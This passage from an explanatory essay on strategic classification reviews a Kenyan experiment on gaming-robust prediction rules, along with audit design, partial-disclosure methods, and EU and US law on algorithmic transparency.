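| Texts sent or received in the evening | 18 | none | −0.12 |
| Calls made | 2 | +0.63 | +0.54 |

The weight on calls hardly changed, because calls are fairly hard to fake, but the weight on texts sent fell by almost three-quarters. The researchers estimate that a typical participant would send 11 fewer texts a week in response to the standard rule's weight, and about 3 fewer in response to the robust rule's.

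In the last eight weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted, for example, that they were high earners. It assigned them at random to a standard or a robust rule, and either hid or disclosed the rule. People who faced a hidden rule knew only the trait and the maximum reward. The others also saw the formula in plain words, such as "plus 5 Ksh. for every 10 calls you make", and a calculator with sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. After someone had been shown a rule for a trait, the app never gave them a hidden rule for that trait.

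When the app disclosed the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in people's behaviour were in the direction that paid more, compared with 39% when it hid the rule and people had to guess.

### The measured cost of disclosure

The researchers compared what each person received with what the person should have received given their true trait. The table shows the typical gap, measured as root mean squared error and averaged across all traits.

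| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Björkegren and colleagues found that disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Replacing the hidden standard rule with a disclosed strategy-robust rule raised error by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). Compared with its own error when hidden, the robust rule's error rose by 11% when disclosed. A 2020 draft gave about 8% instead of 9.3%.

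With both rules disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the robust rule's error was 5% lower, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.495).

Hiding the robust rule made it more accurate here, so the price of opacity was negative, unlike in the lending simulations. The form of the decision may explain the difference, since a person who slightly misjudges a lender's cutoff loses the whole loan, while a similar mistake about a sliding payment loses them a few shillings.

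The cost estimates from the first 19 weeks also predicted that disclosing the robust rules would add $0.36 to their error, and the observed increase was $0.35. An operator could therefore estimate, before disclosing a rule, how much error disclosure would add. The forecast for the standard rules was much less accurate, putting their error after disclosure at $7.78 when it was actually $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method ranks rules well and helps the operator avoid weights that encourage gaming, even when its forecast of the amount of gaming is wrong. The method ranked disclosed rules well only when it accounted for differences in people's ability to game them. Otherwise, its forecasts were about as poor as those that assumed no gaming.

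### How far to trust the Kenyan figures

The evidence that the robust rule beats the standard rule when both are disclosed is stronger than the evidence that disclosure reduces accuracy. Some participants whose behaviour helped to estimate the manipulation costs later faced rules that used the same behaviours, which might have made the results look too good. The appendix therefore repeats the comparison without those participants. The disclosed robust rule still has a smaller error than the disclosed standard rule, $4.11 against $4.68. But in this sample disclosure appears to improve accuracy, because the errors are larger when the rules are hidden, at $4.41 for the robust rule and $5.12 for the standard rule.

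That reversal is probably noise, since the standard error on the $5.12 is $0.45. The figures are averages over the separate rules, so a rule left with few participants can shift them a lot. Still, dropping 14% of the weekly observations of hidden rules raised the standard rule's error by more than a third, and a result that sensitive is a weak basis for an estimate as precise as 23%.

The choice of traits probably favoured the robust method. One criterion was that the two rules for a trait had to differ enough, either in their weights or in how well the researchers expected them to withstand gaming. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that the traits may not be representative. If only hard-to-fake behaviour predicts a trait, the two rules would be nearly the same and the robust method would add little.

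Phone use also predicted the main traits poorly, explaining less than 3% of the differences in income and in whether people scored above the median on an intelligence test. A rule based on such weak predictors has an error only a little over 1% lower than that of paying everybody the same amount. If the other traits were as hard to predict, a flat payment would have been more accurate than either disclosed rule. Some were probably easier to predict, such as the number of texts a person had sent in the first week. But a lender with a strong predictor can lose more accuracy, and also has more reason to accept some gaming to keep using the information.

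The stakes were small, with payments under the disclosed rules averaging less than $4 a week. That was close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, though participants didn't have to pay the money back. In the model, doubling the reward doubles the change in behaviour, and the responses in the experiment were roughly linear. Nobody knows whether this pattern holds for rewards as valuable as a mortgage or a job. Each challenge also lasted only a week, which left little time for people to share or sell tricks.

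Server trouble also affected uploads in two of the final eight weeks and forced the researchers to drop another of them. They recruited about 1,000 more people partway through to replace those who left. People had to opt in each week before they saw their challenge, so they couldn't turn down a rule they disliked at that stage, but they could still fail to upload their data. Because of a coding mistake and the use of preliminary cost estimates, the robust rules differed slightly from the ones the method recommends. The researchers calculated that the median rule still achieved 90% of the possible improvement.

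### Measuring costs more cheaply

Few operators could spend 19 weeks paying people to make phone calls, so the researchers also tried using predictions. They asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States but including 13 experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The correlation between the predicted and measured costs was only 0.30. Even so, a rule for income based on the predictions achieved about 80% of the robust rule's simulated improvement over the standard rule. A rule for intelligence based on the predictions did not improve on the standard rule.

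One respondent pointed out that some of the rewards would be easy to exploit. He wrote that if a call costs 4 cents a minute and pays 2 cents a second, he would call a friend and leave the line open all day. A lender could get such useful warnings at almost no cost by asking its own staff.

The experiment also followed the same people for weeks, while most borrowers apply once. In the appendix, the researchers kept only one rewarded week per person, averaged the results over repeated random draws, and found almost the same costs. An operator with enough applicants could therefore vary its rule slightly at random between people and watch how they respond. Applicants would have to know about the variation to respond to it.

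### Features that are hard to fake

A simpler approach is to leave out whatever people can easily fake. The appendix reports a test of this in which LASSO could select only from the half of the behaviours that were hardest to change, and then only from the hardest quarter. The table shows the predicted errors for disclosed rules.

| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, any behaviour | $3.88 | $4.99 |
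| Standard, hardest half only | $3.60 | $4.99 |
| Standard, hardest quarter only | $3.62 | $5.00 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.59 | $4.98 |

For predicting income, leaving out the easier-to-fake half of the behaviours achieved nearly all of the robust rule's improvement. For intelligence, there was almost nothing to gain, and a stricter limit made the rule slightly worse. Björkegren and colleagues note that a strict limit can exclude every behaviour predictive enough to use. These results are simulations based on the measured costs, but they suggest that an operator who knows roughly which features are hard to fake can do well without a full model.

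Intuition about which features are easy to manipulate can be wrong. Average battery level was one of the better predictors in the experiment and seems innocuous, but people can raise it by keeping the phone plugged in. Complicated measures in the experiment were generally harder to change than simple ones. Participants could easily send more texts, but found it harder to change how much the number varied from day to day.

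Estimates of what it costs people to change their behaviour also need careful reading. The estimation method assumes that a behaviour is hard to change unless the data show otherwise. This is sensible with a small sample, but it means that a high estimate can reflect noisy data rather than a behaviour that is hard to fake. The highest cost in the appendix is for spending more of the week within half a kilometre of the Busara office. Taken literally, it puts the cost of an extra hour and forty minutes there at about $900 million. The preliminary estimate was about $17,000. Neither figure is a realistic estimate of what a Nairobi resident would need to be paid to spend that time there.

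The simple lender could make its feature harder to fake by averaging *x* over 52 weekly statements instead of taking it from one. An applicant who borrows from a cousin for a week to look five points better would raise the average by less than 0.1, so he would have to keep the money all year to get the full five points. But someone who really started saving two months ago, and raised her *x* by 10 points, would have raised her average by only about 1.5. Averaging makes the feature slower to reflect any real change, including bad news such as a lost job.

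### Checking what people claim

An operator that can verify a figure may not need to lower the weight on it. Suppose an applicant who doesn't qualify can gain *G* with a false claim, and the operator audits a share *p* of claims. If an audit exposes the lie, the applicant loses the gain and pays a fine *F*. On average, lying brings in

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*

Lying has a negative expected payoff once the audit probability *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *F*), where *G* is the gain from an unaudited lie and *F* is the fine for a detected one. If the gain is $1,000 and the fine is $4,000, lying stops paying when the operator audits more than 20% of claims. A fine of $9,000 would reduce that to 10%. Without a fine, the operator would have to audit everyone, because a liar who was caught would lose only the money he wasn't entitled to.

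The formula holds only if an audit always exposes a false claim and the applicant can pay the fine. If audits miss a fifth of false claims, the operator must audit more than 25% of claims. If the applicant has only $500, a $4,000 fine deters him no more than a $500 one, and the required share rises to 67%. Heavy fines with few audits are therefore least effective against people who can't pay, who are common among applicants for welfare and small loans.

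The simple lender can save money by auditing selectively. It has no reason to check people it refuses. If nobody can add more than 10 points, it can also trust every report of 70 or above, because the applicant's true score must be at least 60. That leaves reports between 60 and 70, which make up 10 in every hundred when everyone tells the truth. Auditing a fifth of them means checking two applicants in every hundred. The lender can then disclose its cutoff of 60 and make no errors, and no qualified applicant has to inflate their score, as some would with a cutoff of 70.

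Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021) prove in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* that this approach is optimal more generally. When a decision depends on whether a score passes a threshold, the best policy is to give everyone who could have benefited from lying the same probability of being audited. With many features, it can be hard to compute who those people are, and even harder to tell whether a given audit budget is enough to make everyone truthful.

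The lender can and should announce its audit rate as well as its cutoff, because audits deter only people who expect them. It has to keep secret only which applicants it will audit. It also has to keep auditing when the audits find no false reports. Audits that deter perfectly will find none, and a manager looking for savings may cancel them for that reason.

Audits stop people from making false statements, but not from changing their behaviour for show. The participants in Kenya really did make the extra calls, and the cousin's money really was in the account that week, so checking phone and bank records would only have confirmed both.

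### When an audit finds an honest mistake

Auditing a claim against a record can show that the claim is wrong, but not why. Suppose an operator approves 1,000 claims, of which 100 are lies and 50 contain honest mistakes in the applicant's favour. If it audits a fifth of them, it will catch about 20 liars and 10 people who made honest mistakes. If it fines them all and the fines deter every liar, the next round of audits will catch only the 10 or so people who made honest mistakes. So as the fines deter more liars, innocent people become a larger share of those fined.

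The prospect of a fine can also discourage people who qualify. Suppose 5% of honest applicants make a mistake that an audit would treat as a lie. With a 20% audit rate, each honest applicant has a 1% chance of losing the $1,000 benefit and paying $4,000, an average loss of $50. Most people would accept that risk for $1,000, but someone who couldn't afford a $4,000 bill might not apply. The audit's records can also be wrong. In Michigan, the unemployment agency's own averaging of wages made truthful claims look fraudulent.

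The operator could take back the money whenever a claim is wrong, but fine people only when it can prove they meant to deceive. If it can prove intent for half the liars it catches, the average fine per liar caught falls from $4,000 to $2,000, and the operator must audit more than 33% of claims instead of 20%. It could also reduce honest mistakes by showing applicants the figures it already holds and letting them correct errors before it decides.

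## What to disclose, and to whom

A lender can let applicants correct mistakes by showing them the figures it holds about them, and this doesn't reveal the cutoff. If it publishes only the cutoff, applicants learn what to fake and still can't tell whether their own records are right. The lender therefore has to decide on each disclosure separately, and for each audience.

### What people can act on

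Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that few disclosures make gaming practical. One of their examples is a parole board that wants to know whether a prisoner would commit a violent crime if released. The board can't observe that, so its system predicts rearrest instead. It uses features such as earlier arrests, past jobs and behaviour in prison. The records behind these features may contain a mistyped arrest or leave out a job that paid cash.

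Each of these steps can make the decision wrong, but a prisoner has very little influence over them. He usually can't alter the database, so he has to change the behaviour it records. He can't undo an arrest, but he can behave better in prison, which the board may welcome.

The board could therefore announce that its system predicts rearrest without helping any prisoner game it. The public could then object that rearrest isn't the same as violence and depends partly on where the police patrol. Similarly, hospitals needed to know that Epic used billing codes to define sepsis, and no patient could have exploited that information.

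Cofone and Strandburg add that even when a feature is easy to change, people can game it only if the rule is simple enough to act on. When hundreds of features interact, a person may not know which combination of changes would help. But people can work this out together. Cofone and Strandburg's later article cites research on Uber drivers who used online communities to find ways around the company's system, which Uber then kept updating to close the loopholes.

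### The case for withholding

The legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky take the threat of gaming more seriously. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), they describe automated decisions as a game in which people change their behaviour to get better treatment and operators change the algorithm in response. If Bambauer and Zarsky are right, the harm from a disclosure includes any harm from the operator's response, such as a higher cutoff that shuts out qualified people who won't fake their inputs.

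Tax audits are probably the best argument for secrecy. As Cofone and Strandburg report, Zarsky and another legal scholar, Bernard Harcourt, have pointed out that if a tax office publishes its criteria for choosing whom to audit, everyone who doesn't meet them learns that they can cheat safely. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that lying stops paying once the chance of an audit exceeds 20%. The office audits every cash business, and these make up a quarter of all taxpayers. People who know only the overall rate of 25% have reason to be honest. If the office publishes its criterion, the other three-quarters learn that they won't be audited, and they need no skill or money to take advantage of this.

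Police forces make a similar argument about surveillance. An FBI official said in an affidavit that suspects could develop countermeasures if they learned what the bureau's phone-tracking devices can do. American freedom of information law lets agencies withhold investigation techniques, and also guidelines whose release "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law".

Some agencies apply the argument much more broadly. A spokesperson for the Baltimore County police refused to disclose even the legal requirements for using such a device, because this might reveal how officers use it. Knowing whether the police need a warrant seems unlikely to help a suspect evade tracking.

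### What officials worry about

For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people, mostly public servants and contractors, who worked on machine learning projects for governments in five countries. The projects covered areas such as tax, policing, prisons and child protection. He did not record the conversations, and he warns that the interviews aren't a representative survey.

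Several people feared that the public would game the systems. One contractor worried that a criminal gang might send nine "guinea pigs" through an application process to find a way for a tenth to get a passport. The head of analytics at a tax agency was willing to disclose the sectors in which it modelled fraud, but not the model's weights, because disclosing them might make the model less useful.

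Others worried about what to disclose to their own staff. A second tax agency told its auditors what the model was looking for, such as businesses at risk of bankruptcy within six months, but not which features had raised a particular firm's risk. It feared that auditors would follow those features instead of the model's results. The fraud that auditors find also becomes training data for the next model. If they learned that the model gives extra weight to restaurants, they might search restaurants harder and find more fraud there, and the next model would give restaurants even more weight. The agency also worried that auditors with a financial stake in their cases might spot a fraud early and let it grow.

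Colombia's poverty score showed how much damage staff can do when they know a formula. But withholding the formula can make staff less willing to use the system. Some tax agencies in Veale's interviews chose simpler models than they could have built because colleagues were more willing to use ones whose logic they understood.

Most of the interviewees' worries about gaming were hypothetical. Prison services in Britain and the Netherlands had already published the weights of their reoffending models, and police in Durham, England, had disclosed how important each feature was in theirs. Veale doesn't report whether anyone gamed these systems. The Dutch model would be difficult to game because it is "static", meaning that it relies on facts a prisoner can't change, such as criminal history.

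### Error rates as a reason to ask for more

An operator may also have reasons for secrecy that it prefers not to mention. In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg treat operators as agents who are supposed to serve the public but also have interests of their own. A company with more good applicants than jobs loses little when its software rejects some of them, so it may not notice or care if most of those rejected are women. Amazon once developed CV-screening software that put women at a disadvantage. A company with such software could say it was keeping it secret to stop applicants from gaming it, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether this was the real reason.

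Cofone and Strandburg propose that operators of important systems publish two sets of figures that are of no use for gaming: how decisions turn out for each social group, and each group's error profile, or rates of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. An overall accuracy figure can hide differences between groups. For example, a system that is right about 97% of group A and 65% of group B is right about 90% of people overall if A makes up 78% of the population and B the rest.

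A regulator or court would then look for suspicious patterns. Wrongly refusing food aid does more harm than wrongly granting it, so an aid office should make more wrongful grants than wrongful refusals. If the figures showed the reverse, or a large gap between groups, the regulator would presume something was wrong, and the office would have to explain the pattern. If its explanation was unconvincing, it would have to disclose more.

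An operator's error rates can also cast doubt on its claim that it needs secrecy to prevent gaming. Cofone and Strandburg would be suspicious of this claim from an operator that approves many undeserving people, because it has shown little concern about wrongful approvals. If an operator approves few undeserving people but refuses many deserving ones, its worry about gaming is more plausible, but disclosure would also help many people correct wrong decisions.

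They also argue that an accurate rule is usually hard to game. A charity that hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years will mostly get committed applicants, and few uncommitted people would volunteer that long just to get the job. A rule that requires only ten hours in total is easy to game, but it is also inaccurate even when nobody games it. They allow an exception for accidental connections, such as a gang's meeting place, which identifies members only until they learn that the police are watching it.

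That exception may be larger than they suggest. Learning algorithms use any feature that predicts the outcome, whether or not it is hard to fake. An operator usually measures errors among people who don't know the rule, so a low error rate doesn't show what would happen after disclosure. The simple lender's secret cutoff of 60 made no errors until applicants learned it. Error rates are a good reason to ask an operator questions, but the operator still needs evidence of how hard each feature is to fake.

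Another difficulty is that operators often don't know their error rates. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that operators should at least publish an estimate and the method behind it, and that an operator with no estimate shouldn't be using the system for important decisions. They add that anyone can compare approval rates between groups without knowing who deserved approval. Under their proposal, the operator would have to explain a difference in approval rates, even though such a difference doesn't prove bias.

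Companies also cite trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a firm may need secrecy to recover what it spent on an accurate system. But they see little reason for it when a government has paid for a custom-built system, since the price already covers development. None of Veale's interviewees raised trade secrets as a problem. Many of their agencies had built their own systems or kept the rights to what contractors built.

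Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret rule is sometimes the best available, because a rule that nobody could game would be too expensive or too inaccurate. Even then, they would usually let an oversight body see the rule. The operator could also publish where its data came from, whom the data represent and what the system is for.

### Examples that leave out the cutoff

A lender can also explain its rule by publishing anonymous past applications and its decision on each. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, propose choosing typical cases and leaving out those closest to the decision boundary. Applicants then get a general idea of the rule without learning exactly where the boundary is.

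Suppose the simple lender publishes a refusal at 59 and an approval at 61. An applicant at 55 then knows that faking six more points will get him a loan and cost him six-tenths of the loan's value. If the lender instead publishes only refusals up to 54 and approvals from 66 upwards, the cutoff could be anywhere in a range of 12 points. For an applicant who thinks every value in the range equally likely, each faked point adds a one-in-twelve chance of a loan but costs one-tenth of the loan's value, so faking isn't worthwhile. The lender then makes no errors, even though it has shown how it treats 88% of its applicants.

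This works only if applicants don't ask how the lender chose its examples. If they guess that the lender left the same gap on each side of the cutoff, they will put it at exactly 60, halfway between 54 and 66. Yan and Zhang assume that applicants don't reason this way. The lender could make the cutoff harder to guess by leaving an uneven gap, such as 50 to 63.

With several features, leaving out more cases doesn't always help. Yan and Zhang prove that it never makes applicants more certain of the boundary if three conditions hold:

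- The rule is linear, and its boundary passes through the centre of the population.
- Applicants are spread evenly in every direction around that centre.
- Applicants consider every rule of this kind equally likely.

The guarantee fails if any one of these conditions is not met. In one counterexample, no matter how many cases the operator leaves out, someone who changes their features can still expect their chance of approval to rise by at least 33 percentage points.

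They tested the method on a dataset of credit card defaults, leaving out up to 75% of the examples. With a linear rule, applicants' certainty about the boundary generally fell, and much of the drop came from leaving out only a few examples. But certainty did not fall steadily, so a standard shortcut for finding the smallest sufficient share of examples to leave out, which assumes that it does, was sometimes off by as much as 55 percentage points. An operator would do better to try leaving out small shares first.

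With neural networks trained on another credit dataset, the result depended on how much applicants knew about the training. If they knew all the settings, some could still be very sure of gaining from a change. If they had to guess the settings, leaving out examples reduced their certainty, and the shortcut found the right amount to leave out. No real applicants took part in these tests, so the results show what people could work out from the examples, not what they would do.

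The main objection is that the method withholds information from those who need it most. An applicant at 57 who could save enough to reach a genuine 60 would benefit from knowing how close she is, but she can't learn this from the examples. She could learn it from a counterfactual explanation, but Yan and Zhang rule those out because they are designed to point to the boundary. They also found that leaving out examples affected some groups more than others.

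### Announcing several possible rules

Another form of partial disclosure is to announce a set of rules that includes the real one. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a firm that tells applicants its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but doesn't say which. Someone who is good at only one has to prepare for both or risk failing. In their model, people don't take risks, so they change their features only if they can satisfy every rule in the set.

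Suppose the simple lender uses a cutoff of 60 but says only that it's between 60 and 70. Cautious applicants below 60 don't fake, because they can't reach 70. Everyone at 60 or above gets a loan, so the lender makes no errors. A real cutoff of 70 would reject qualified applicants who won't fake. But with the range, cautious applicants between 60 and 70 still pay for points they don't need. Once borrowers learn from each other that 60 is enough, people below 60 will start faking again.

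With several features, announcing a set of rules can give more accurate results than disclosing any single rule of the same type. On artificial data, Hikri and Rosenfeld's best disclosed linear rule was right 88.4% of the time, allowing for gaming. Adding one decoy rule to the announcement raised this to 94.5%, and adding two raised it to 99.2%. They designed the data so that three straight lines could separate the two groups, so gains on real data would probably be smaller.

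They also used American census records to predict who had a job, with simulated responses. The announcement gave a range for each feature's weight. Accuracy rose as they allowed wider ranges, then levelled off before the ranges reached the maximum allowed. In another test, they trained a rule for full disclosure, then made the announcement vague. Accuracy quickly fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing, because about half the people in the sample had jobs. An operator therefore can't take a rule designed around people's responses and simply describe it less precisely, for much the same reason that the simple lender can't hide a cutoff of 70.

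More vagueness can help or hurt applicants. In a further test on artificial data, as the number of announced rules increased, the burden on qualified people of securing approval first fell, then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that a regulator limit how vague an operator may be and let the operator choose within that limit.

Neither form of partial disclosure helps people check decisions about themselves. Suppose an applicant's true *x* is 62, but faulty software takes 10 points off her record and the lender refuses her. If she knows only that the cutoff is between 60 and 70, she has no reason to suspect a mistake. Examples with a gap between 54 and 66 don't help her either. But if the lender showed her the 52 in its records, she could spot the error, and she would learn nothing about the cutoff that the examples hadn't already shown.

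### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that an organisation makes about them by purely automated means. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check.

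The court ruled that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. As in Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, the company doesn't get to decide alone.

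The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Yan and Zhang rule out. It would reveal the simple lender's cutoff. The judgment was about trade secrets and other people's data, so it doesn't settle cases where a company's only objection is gaming. The GDPR does let countries restrict the right by law for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting tax revenue, which could cover a tax office's audit criteria.

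The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main reasons for the decision. It covers harmful decisions based on most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including many used for credit, hiring and public benefits. Unlike the GDPR's right, it also covers partly automated decisions. The right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Because the right depends on a system being high-risk, people probably can't rely on it before then.

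### Two governments that kept their models secret

The US Internal Revenue Service gives tax returns a score that helps it decide which ones to audit. It keeps the formula and the scores secret, whereas Americans can see their own credit scores. Cofone and Strandburg cite a 2012 federal case in California, Huene v. US Department of the Treasury, in which a judge accepted that people who knew their scores could try to lower them to avoid an audit.

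The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from different agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It kept the risk model secret so that people couldn't adapt their behaviour to it. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

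The American case was about access to information, while the Dutch court decided whether the system had enough safeguards to be lawful. An agency may have a good reason to hide a model from the public, but that doesn't justify exempting it from independent review.

### Who can check what

The table compares four audiences for information about a lender's system.

| Audience | What they can check | What they can't check | What could leak |
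|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Error rates and approval rates by group, data sources, what the system predicts | Any single decision | Whatever the lender publishes reaches every applicant |
| The person judged | Whether her own data are right and the reasons make sense | Whether the lender treats others the same way | Little from one letter if the rule is complicated, more if people compare letters |
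| An auditor | The whole model, by rerunning past decisions and testing changes | Whether a plausible record is true, unless there is another source | The whole rule, but only through a few people |
| A court | A disputed decision, using evidence from both sides | Decisions that nobody challenges | Whatever comes out in hearings or the judgment |

No single audience can catch every kind of error. Suppose an applicant's true *x* is 65 but the lender has recorded 55. An auditor with access to the whole model would see 55, apply the cutoff of 60 and conclude that the refusal was correct. The applicant would recognise that 55 was wrong. But if the lender secretly used a cutoff of 65 for people from her neighbourhood, she couldn't tell from the figures in her file, while an auditor could find the higher cutoff by comparing decisions across neighbourhoods.

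The lender can therefore show each applicant their own record, give an auditor the model and past decisions, and publish error rates by group. An applicant who scores 55 can't learn from any of this how many points to fake. But if he asks for an explanation under the GDPR, the lender may have to tell him what figure would have got him the loan. It can do so safely if it checks enough of the figures just above the cutoff against bank records.
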